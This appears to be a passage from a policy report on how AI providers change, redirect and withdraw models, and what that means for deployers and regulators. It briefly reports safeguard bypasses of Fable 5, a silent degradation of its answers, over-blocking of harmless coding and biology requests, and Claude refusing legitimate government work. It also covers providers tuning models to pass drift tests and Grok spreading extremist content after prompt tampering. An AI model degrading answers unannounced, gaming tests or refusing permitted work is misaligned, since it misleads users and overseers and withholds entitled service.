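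Even with a full notice period, customers can find it hard to plan a move, because the recommended replacement may change. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5 and gave customers until 11 December to move. In August it listed gpt-5.6-sol as the recommended replacement, but by November it listed gpt-6.1-sol. A supplier that had spent the summer testing gpt-5.6-sol could still move to it, although OpenAI no longer recommended it as the replacement, while one that had waited could choose the newer model but had less time to test it.

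Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. It gave about six months' notice for two retirements announced in the first half of 2025, but only 60 to 62 days in all five of its 2026 announcements. It partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027.

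By the calculation in the previous section, an employer with 100 applications a week needs about 20 weeks to notice its error rate rising from 10% to 12%. Six months' notice leaves time for a trial of that length, but 60 days' notice doesn't, so a supplier to such an employer would have to test the replacement on stored CVs or pool results from several customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model that is about to be retired. Anthropic sends those emails for its own API and tells customers on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a supplier can set up an automatic warning instead of relying on somebody to open an email.

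### Google's redirected models

On 8 October 2026 Google marked gemini-3.7-flash for retirement and started sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. The older model had been generally available for only 56 days, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it until the end of December. Google's changelog contains no earlier warning. On the same day Google also redirected requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash.

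These were versioned names, not aliases containing "latest". A supplier that had used a versioned name to keep its model fixed would still have been moved to a different model, and its software might have kept running without an error.

A statement that a model will remain available may not help customers for long either. On 18 September, Google told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes companies' announcements, Google announced 45 days later that it would redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to replacement models from 1 December. Besides getting answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro customers would pay that model's prices, and some of their existing settings would no longer work.

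Releasebot also lists a redirection of Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after the model's general release. Google warned that the replacement might spend longer reasoning about complex tasks, which can increase costs and delays, and advised customers to check their time limits and spending settings. The notice is useful because it describes a likely change in behaviour, but two weeks is a short time to act on it.

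The arrangement has also varied between Google's services. Google has said in its cloud documentation that requests to retired models typically return an error. Two employers that both use Gemini could therefore experience a model's retirement quite differently, depending on which Google service their suppliers buy from.

### Changes that retire nothing

Notice periods mostly don't apply to changes in a model that keeps its name and stays in service. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model identifier, but it doesn't promise to announce changes to the surrounding software. OpenAI's notice periods cover model retirement, so they would not have applied to the image-processing bug it fixed in September 2026.

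Google makes an unusual promise to email customers two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias. Even this may not give them time to test the new model. On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and put it behind gemini-flash-latest on the same day. Its changelog lists no earlier preview of that model, so customers emailed two weeks beforehand would have had nothing to test until the day of the switch.

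Providers can also remove controls that customers use to keep answers steady. Anthropic dropped the temperature setting and two related ones from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Google had deprecated the same three settings in July. Both companies announced the changes, and Anthropic's customers can still set the temperature on some older models by staying on an earlier API version. But the B3IT test described in the previous section depends on setting the temperature as low as possible, so a supplier that moves to a newer model may lose this way of checking whether the model has changed.

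### Why an uptime guarantee doesn't help

Many service contracts promise *uptime*, the share of time a service is available. A guarantee of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the service is down for longer, the customer typically gets a credit against its bill.

Providers usually measure uptime by counting failed requests. A request that returns "58" when it would have returned "64" last week still counts as successful. If an update changes 120 interviews a week across the twenty employers and every request gets an answer, uptime for the month is 100%. The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 also changed answers without making requests fail.

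A contract could cover behaviour as well. The supplier and provider might agree on 500 stored CVs and require that at least 95% of their scores stay within three points. They would need to allow for ordinary variation between runs. More seriously, an improvement could break this requirement as easily as a fault could. If an update corrected the scores of nurses with a foreign certificate, those scores would have to move by more than three points. The contract would need a way to approve good changes, so somebody would have to judge them before they go live.

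### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products with particular uses. Under Article 53, the company behind a general-purpose model must give businesses that build on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and keep that information up to date. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

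Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, input and output formats, and information about its training data. New weights could change several of these. A reworded system prompt probably wouldn't change any, because the list doesn't mention system prompts. A customer could argue that the list covers a new router, because it includes, where applicable, how the model interacts with software outside it and the versions of related software.

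Even if it does, the provider only has to keep a document current and make it available. Article 53 sets no deadline for telling customers about an update and doesn't require the provider to contact them.

Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its transparency chapter agree to update their documentation for new versions of a model, keep the old documentation for ten years, and answer requests from businesses that build on the model, normally within 14 days. A supplier can therefore ask the model's developer about a suspected change, but only after noticing something itself.

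The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs the chapter must revise its safety report if a change, such as further training, seriously weakens its reasons for considering the model safe. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to customers. The report covers dangers such as weapons and loss of control, so an update that only changed job applicants' scores would probably not require a revision.

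### When is a change a "substantial modification"?

Software that filters job applications is "high-risk" under the Act. Before selling it, the supplier must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The supplier must assess it again after any *substantial modification*.

A change after sale is substantial if the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. Suppose a provider starts routing long CVs to a smaller model. The supplier hadn't planned for this, and the purpose is still to rank applicants, so the change is substantial only if it affects compliance. If the supplier's instructions declare an accuracy of 90% and the new route achieves 80%, there is a good case that the change is substantial. The case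 is much weaker if accuracy stays at 90% but the model rejects different people.

The same test applies to a new system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "substantial" and "material" lack clear behavioural thresholds. The Act defines a substantial modification, but the definition depends on the effects of a change, so somebody has to measure them. In the hiring example, the supplier has a duty to reassess the product but needs information held by the provider to know when to do so.

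Article 25 offers a partial solution. The supplier of a high-risk product and a company that provides one of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical help the supplier needs. A supplier could use this agreement to ask for a dated notice of every change to the router or system prompt. A large provider may refuse to alter its standard terms for a small customer, but the supplier would at least have a legal reason to ask.

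The Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result as a model provider. The modification must use more than about a third of the computing that trained the original. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, this guidance mainly concerns fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt involves no training, so it can't reach the threshold.

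The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest, so suppliers need to check which date applies to them. The duties on general-purpose models have a separate timetable.

### Banks and insurers

Financial firms in the EU have had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since 17 January 2025. DORA regulates their dependence on technology companies, largely through the contracts they sign. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must set precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. The technology company must also report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

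Whether a routing change triggers that duty depends on what the bank has put in the contract. Suppose a bank uses a model to help decide on loans. If the agreed service level covers only uptime and speed, the provider doesn't have to report a new router that keeps the service fast and available. If the contract also requires stable results on a set of stored loan applications, the provider might have to report the same change. DORA allows such targets but doesn't require banks to ask for them.

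DORA also requires financial firms to record, test and approve changes to their own systems. A bank can do this when it switches to a new snapshot, but not when a provider changes the system prompt without telling it.

Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to its supervisor. Combining these registers can show that many banks depend on the same supplier. No one has comparable information about the twenty employers.

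European supervisors can also designate a technology company as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors might therefore directly oversee Amazon, which hosts the model, but not Anthropic, which develops it. Designation would let supervisors examine how a company manages changes, but it wouldn't entitle every customer to a notice each time the company changes a prompt.

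Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, with rules in force since 1 January 2025. The rules bind a company only after the Treasury designates it, which the Treasury can do if a failure of the company's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury had designated no companies by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

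A designated company would have to manage changes to its important services systematically and report serious incidents to regulators and affected firms. An unannounced routing change would fall under the first duty, but the company would have to report it only if it caused serious disruption or seriously affected the firms' data or other assets. A harmful change in loan scores might meet that threshold, but a small shift that nobody had noticed would be unlikely to.

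### Agreeing changes in advance

The maker of a medical device normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve certain future changes when the maker first applies, under a *predetermined change control plan*.

In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks the maker for a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For software that detects strokes on brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that each new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set. The maker could then release a version that finds 96% without another application, but the plan wouldn't cover one that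 finds 93%.

This works well when the maker controls the model. If the software relied on an outside provider's model, the plan would not cover an unannounced change to the router or system prompt, because the maker would not have described or tested it. If the maker found out, it would have to decide whether the change was significant enough to require a new application.

American rules on manufacturing quality address that gap more directly. Since February 2026 they have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires a device maker's purchasing terms to include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will notify the maker before making any change that affects whether the product meets the agreed requirements. A device maker that buys access to a model could ask for such an agreement to cover changes to prompts and routers. Of the rules discussed here,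 this one comes closest to requiring advance notice of an ordinary update, but it binds the device maker, and the model's provider has to give notice under it only if a contract says so.

### A proposal for three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
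|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, router, filters or computing budget | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

A capability trigger might have missed OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, because the update did well on standard tests. A drift trigger could have caught the change if it measured tone. The component trigger would have covered Anthropic's decisions in 2026 to lower Claude Code's reasoning effort and limit the length of its answers, if the rule extended to such products. Anthropic announced the first of these anyway. None of the triggers would reliably have exposed the bug that made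 Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, because Anthropic didn't know it had made that change.

The component trigger is probably the most useful to a deployer. It requires no agreement on what counts as a large change, and a supplier would know from a dated entry when to rerun its stored CVs. It would also cover the changes to system prompts and routers that most of the laws above leave out.

A log of every change could be too long to read. If even a tenth of the configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI marked a real change, the log could gain a couple of entries a week for some models. Providers would need to group minor changes or let customers filter them. They may object that details of a new safety filter would help people evade it, but an entry could give the date and type of change without explaining how the filter works.

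Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because the rules would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and make it harder to change models quickly. They answer this objection by pointing out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already work under formal rules about changes. The comparison is fair evidence that such rules are possible, but those companies don't usually change a product several times a month. The numerical thresholds for the first two triggers are also undecided, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations.

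The proposal comes with a legal *safe harbour* for benchmarking, which would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. A recruitment supplier that checks a model for its own business might not qualify because its aim is commercial, although its customers would benefit from the check.

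### Would providers optimise for the tests?

Any threshold gives providers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the drift trigger applies when more than 5% of answers to 1,000 published prompts change. A provider finds that its new version changes 7%, so it adjusts the model until the figure is 4%. Answers to other prompts, including those about nurses' CVs, may still change as much as they did before the adjustment. The provider needn't intend to deceive anyone, because its engineers may see the published prompts as one more test to pass before release.

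Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this objection and suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set. Secret prompts would help a good deal. If a new version changes 7% of answers overall, a test with 1,000 random secret prompts would give a figure above 5% more than 99% of the time. But the provider would learn something from each result, so the testers would have to keep replacing the prompts.

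A secret set can also miss a change that affects few people. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a foreign nursing certificate, the set will contain about one such prompt on average and often none. An update could change the score of every nurse with that certificate and barely move the overall figure. The component trigger avoids this problem because it depends on what the provider altered, not on how the model scored. But outsiders can't inspect most system prompts and routers, so they would have to trust the provider to record each change, or the provider would have to give an auditor access to its internal records.

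## Who can change or withdraw a widely used model?

Deployers could use a public record of changes to see what had happened to a model, but the provider would usually still decide what happens to it. In 2025 and 2026, individual employees and the US government also changed or withdrew widely used models.

### How concentrated is the supply?

How widely a model is used depends on whether one counts organisations, spending or requests. Suppose eighteen of the twenty employers are small and each send 100 CVs a week to model A, at 4p a CV, and the other two are large and each send 2,000 a week to model B, at 1p a CV. Model A then accounts for 90% of the organisations, 64% of the spending and 31% of the requests. A faulty update to A would affect nearly every employer but less than a third of the applications.

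Official surveys give the share of businesses that use AI, but not the share that use each provider. Competition authorities have mostly studied the companies around the models. In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Both companies host AI models, so their shares of this spending help to show who controls the computers, but not whose models run on them.

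The usual source for language models' market shares is Menlo Ventures, an investor with a large stake in Anthropic. It estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. American competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, and they call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. These three shares alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441, or 2,770. The total would still be about 2,580 if the three companies divided their 88% equally, so the market would count as highly concentrated even if Menlo overstated Anthropic's share at the expense of the other two. The estimate is a year old, and the shares have changed quickly in the past.

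Usage looks less concentrated in data from OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies. In late 2025, models with openly published weights handled about a third of the text that passed through OpenRouter, whereas Menlo put them at about 11% of business use. The two figures cover different customers, since Menlo surveyed established businesses and people choose OpenRouter partly because it makes trying other models easy.

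There is no good count of how many organisations depend on each model, directly or through a supplier. That count would be the most useful figure for assessing a shared error.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged a model of this class too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

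Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export powers. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

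| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: customers worldwide. Mythos 5: a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department order | No customers |
| 26 June | Government approves a partial return | Mythos 5: selected American organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | No change until the next day |
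| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Customers of Anthropic's own platforms, then those of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft |

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could do the same.

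Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its own tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all releases of leading models. But the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

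The comparison with other models is the best technical evidence on either side, but Anthropic ran those tests itself. The government explained its reasons in much less detail, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse. Some people Kahn quotes suspected that the order was further punishment for Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

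Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models after the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own supply of AI.

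The usual precautions, pinning a version and using a cloud host, would not have kept Fable 5 available to deployers. Pinning fixes which version a deployer requests, but the provider must still be willing and allowed to serve it. Cloud hosts sometimes keep a model for months after its provider retires it, but this time their customers also lost access, and regained it later than Anthropic's direct customers did.

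### What deployers did meanwhile

There is little evidence of how deployers coped during the 19 days. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every product that called the two models, check aliases and fallback rules, and consider whether their own policies required tests before they switched to another model. This is good evidence of the problems lawyers expected, but it doesn't show which ones occurred. *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by a small news site called The Executive Brief, reported that open sessions ended in errors and that new queries went to older models such as Opus 4.8. If so, some people changed model without choosing to.

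The disruption was probably smaller than it would have been a few months later, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and a careful supplier would still have been testing it. A supplier that had stayed on Opus 4.8 could carry on as before. Greenberg Traurig singled out companies whose software adopts the latest model automatically.

Suppose all the suppliers to the twenty employers had already moved to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was the obvious fallback because Anthropic also made it and had said it was unaffected. If the suppliers had all switched to it, every employer's shortlist would have changed over the same weekend, and many would have changed again when Fable 5 returned in July. A withdrawal can therefore change many employers' shortlists at once, just as an update can, although the suppliers would at least know the date.

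### What had changed when Fable 5 returned

Anthropic added a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, particularly in routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

That rule could affect products unrelated to hacking, such as software that scores job applicants. A security engineer's CV might trigger the classifier by describing years of finding flaws in software. Opus 4.8 would then score that engineer, while Fable 5 scored the other applicants for the same job. The recruiter would know only if the supplier's software recorded Anthropic's notice and passed it on. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the return, users were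 complaining about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic promised to get better at separating misuse from legitimate work.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* also describes a different kind of safeguard. At launch, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models. Users would notice a refusal, but they may mistake a weaker answer for the best the model can do.

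It is not clear whether Anthropic told users about this safeguard. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update* says Anthropic later made Fable 5's classifiers visible and so ended a "silent downgrade", but does not identify the safeguard. Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June focus on cybersecurity and do not mention weaker answers about building AI. The company could have described the safeguard in its launch documents without notifying users in the answers. Some users probably received weaker answers without a warning, but the evidence for this is one loosely worded article.

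### One employee and a system prompt

The order against Fable 5 became public within hours, but a change made by one person inside a provider might not become public that quickly, as three incidents in 2025 involving Grok suggest. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions from users of the social network X.

In February, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

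On 14 May Grok started to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed its review process. The company did not name the person, but it seems to have suspected an employee, because it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish its prompts and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

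Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July. This time xAI blamed an ordinary update instead of an individual. The update included code that gave Grok outdated instructions, and for 16 hours Grok echoed extremist posts by X users.

All three faults were in the chatbot on X, and there is no public evidence that they altered products other companies had built on xAI's API. But a provider may also put its own instructions or filters around API requests, and an employee with the same access could then change the scores at all twenty employers by adding a sentence. People noticed Grok's behaviour quickly because the answers were public and bizarre. If the added sentence were an instruction to be wary of applicants who had changed careers, recruiters would see nothing odd in the scores.

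A change to the prompt would be harder to make if a second employee had to review it. Publishing the prompt also helps, though outsiders still have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

### The Pentagon's objection to a provider's control

The US Department of War (the Pentagon) excluded Anthropic from its systems partly because of the company's influence over its own model, Claude. The department had used Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a *supply chain risk*, a status that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems.

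Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's justification, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also argued that the department would rely on a "black box" that could contain hidden biases.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
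|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, known as section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Decision | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also reviews the technical evidence, which the government did not rebut. Once the department has installed a version of Claude, that version stays the same, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train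 a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access an installed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

The D.C. Circuit majority thought the risk remained even without a remote switch, because Anthropic decides how Claude will behave whenever it trains a replacement and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version for ever. The court described such a frozen system as "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but they read the 2018 law to mean that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. They also noted that restrictions built into Claude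 had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering deliberate, deceptive attacks, which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). By contrast, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty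 that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Judge Lin considered the version of Claude that the department had already installed, which was stable. The appeals judges considered the versions it would need later. Commercial deployers also need a newer version when a pinned snapshot nears retirement.

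The majority's point about training applies to every provider, because each shapes its own new versions. Anthropic differed from the department's other suppliers mainly in refusing the contract term. The ruling is therefore better evidence that judges take this form of dependence seriously than that Claude was unusually dangerous. The ruling may not be final. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

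An ordinary deployer has less protection than the Pentagon had. The commercial version of Claude runs with safeguards that can intervene during a request, while the limited monitoring in the government version could not affect its answers. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to adjust the service. A small recruitment supplier with the same problem could expect less attention.

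### How far does competition limit this power?

One view is that a provider is technically able to change a model as it likes but has a strong commercial reason not to, because customers it treats badly can leave. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. When ChatGPT users protested at the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI brought it back within days.

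Competition between providers is most effective at discouraging changes that customers can see, such as a price rise or the withdrawal of a model. A supplier has no reason to leave a provider over a change in applicants' scores that it never noticed. In the example where an update moved 120 interviews a week to different people, all twenty employers would have kept paying.

A programmer can often switch a product to another model in minutes, but the supplier then has to check the new model's scores, how it handles personal data and whether it meets promises made to customers. Menlo reported in mid-2025 that 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the provider they already used. Some of those that stayed may have been satisfied with their provider. Switching between cloud companies is rarer, at fewer than 1% of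 British customers a year, according to the CMA.

When President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, some could drop Claude much faster than others. The personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told staff to work out which of their systems depended on it and to look for alternatives. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days. A department can turn off a chatbot quickly, but may need months to remove a model built into its systems. The California court's record shows how quickly the agencies removed Claude, but contains little about how well their work went afterwards.

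Competition protects deployers least when a government restricts several providers at once. Sobhan reported that while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. Customers could still use both companies' older models, but a deployer that wanted the newest American models could not avoid the restrictions by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI.

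### Models that a developer cannot take back

A deployer that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself doesn't need the developer's permission to keep using the model. As with an ordinary software library, the deployer decides when to change version, and any fault in the old version remains until then.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the computers of service providers in the United States. An assistant based on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash, which also uses Chinese models, had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. Alibaba therefore has no Airbnb account to close in a dispute. The American service providers may still be able to change the software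 that runs the model's weights.

Those examples come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose Republican chairmen regard the trend as a threat. In their report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare the trend with the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The committees accept that American companies choose the Chinese models because these models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no open model that matches them at that price.

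One objection to relying on open-weight models is that deployers will come to depend on the developer for future versions. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to the country's best models. If Alibaba stopped publishing better versions of Qwen, Airbnb could keep running the one it has, but it would fall behind. This is a milder dependence than that of Fable 5's customers, who lost the version they were already using.

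The chairmen also warn that training can leave a model with behaviour that ordinary tests don't detect. A company that runs the weights on its own machines can keep customers' data away from China, but it cannot remove a bias it hasn't found. Closed American models can have undetected biases too, as Michael's complaint about black boxes implies. The two kinds of model differ in who might have put the bias there and why, and companies will judge that risk differently for a holiday booking and for a power station.

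Attackers can also strip the safeguards from an openly published model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report describes breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public accounts, the attacker used a DeepSeek model. This risk raises a serious question about whether developers should publish such weights at all, but it is a weak argument against Airbnb's use of Qwen, because attackers can download the same files whether or not Airbnb uses them.

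The report's point about tracing is the most relevant to shared errors. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Twenty employers could buy from suppliers that each advertise their own model, yet all those models could be adapted from the same version of Qwen. A sudden update by Alibaba would not affect them, but the nurse with the foreign certificate might get the same low score from all of them.

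The Huawei comparison is strongest on the time and money needed for removal. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. For a single product, the chairmen themselves speak of months of work, closer to the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude.

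## What can providers and customers do, and what does each measure cost?

A faulty update does less damage if it reaches few organisations before somebody notices the fault. Providers can limit its reach through *staged release*, in which they give an update to a small share of users first and extend it to more only if the results stay good. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update without staging it. Its customers include 538 of the thousand largest American companies, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike executive's statement to Congress.

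### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a small file of new detection rules to sensors on Windows computers, and the computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then about 8.5 million devices had crashed, the chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives committee told a hearing, and airlines had grounded flights and hospitals had cancelled procedures.

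CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every earlier set of rules accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to read it. Then one of the new rules required a particular value there, and the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

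CrowdStrike customers could already take a precaution much like pinning, by staying one or two sensor versions (N-1 or N-2) behind the latest (N). But this choice covered only the sensor program, and CrowdStrike sent the detection rules separately to every online Windows computer with sensor version 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many of the crashed computers were a version behind, but 7.11 had been out for almost five months, so many customers who had chosen to wait were probably already using it. Pinning a model is limited in the same way, since it fixes the weights but not the router or filters around them.

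Before the July crash, CrowdStrike staged its sensor releases, sending them to its own staff and then to early adopters before everyone else, but it did not stage its rules. It now sends new rules to a small test group and then to successively wider groups, waiting at each step to collect data. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. Customers can now also choose whether to receive new rules early or late (The Record, *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident*, 2024).

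Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed its customers' computers with an update in 2007, then began releasing updates in increments and built a way to undo them automatically.

Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet loaded it. CrowdStrike and its customers had to repair the others, at first by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of the sensors back online. A provider can undo a model update more easily, because the next request goes to the old version. But this doesn't reverse the decisions customers made in the meantime. If an employer rejected someone on Tuesday and the provider restored the old model on Friday, the employer won't reconsider that person unless the provider tells customers which hours to check.

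### Staged release when nothing crashes

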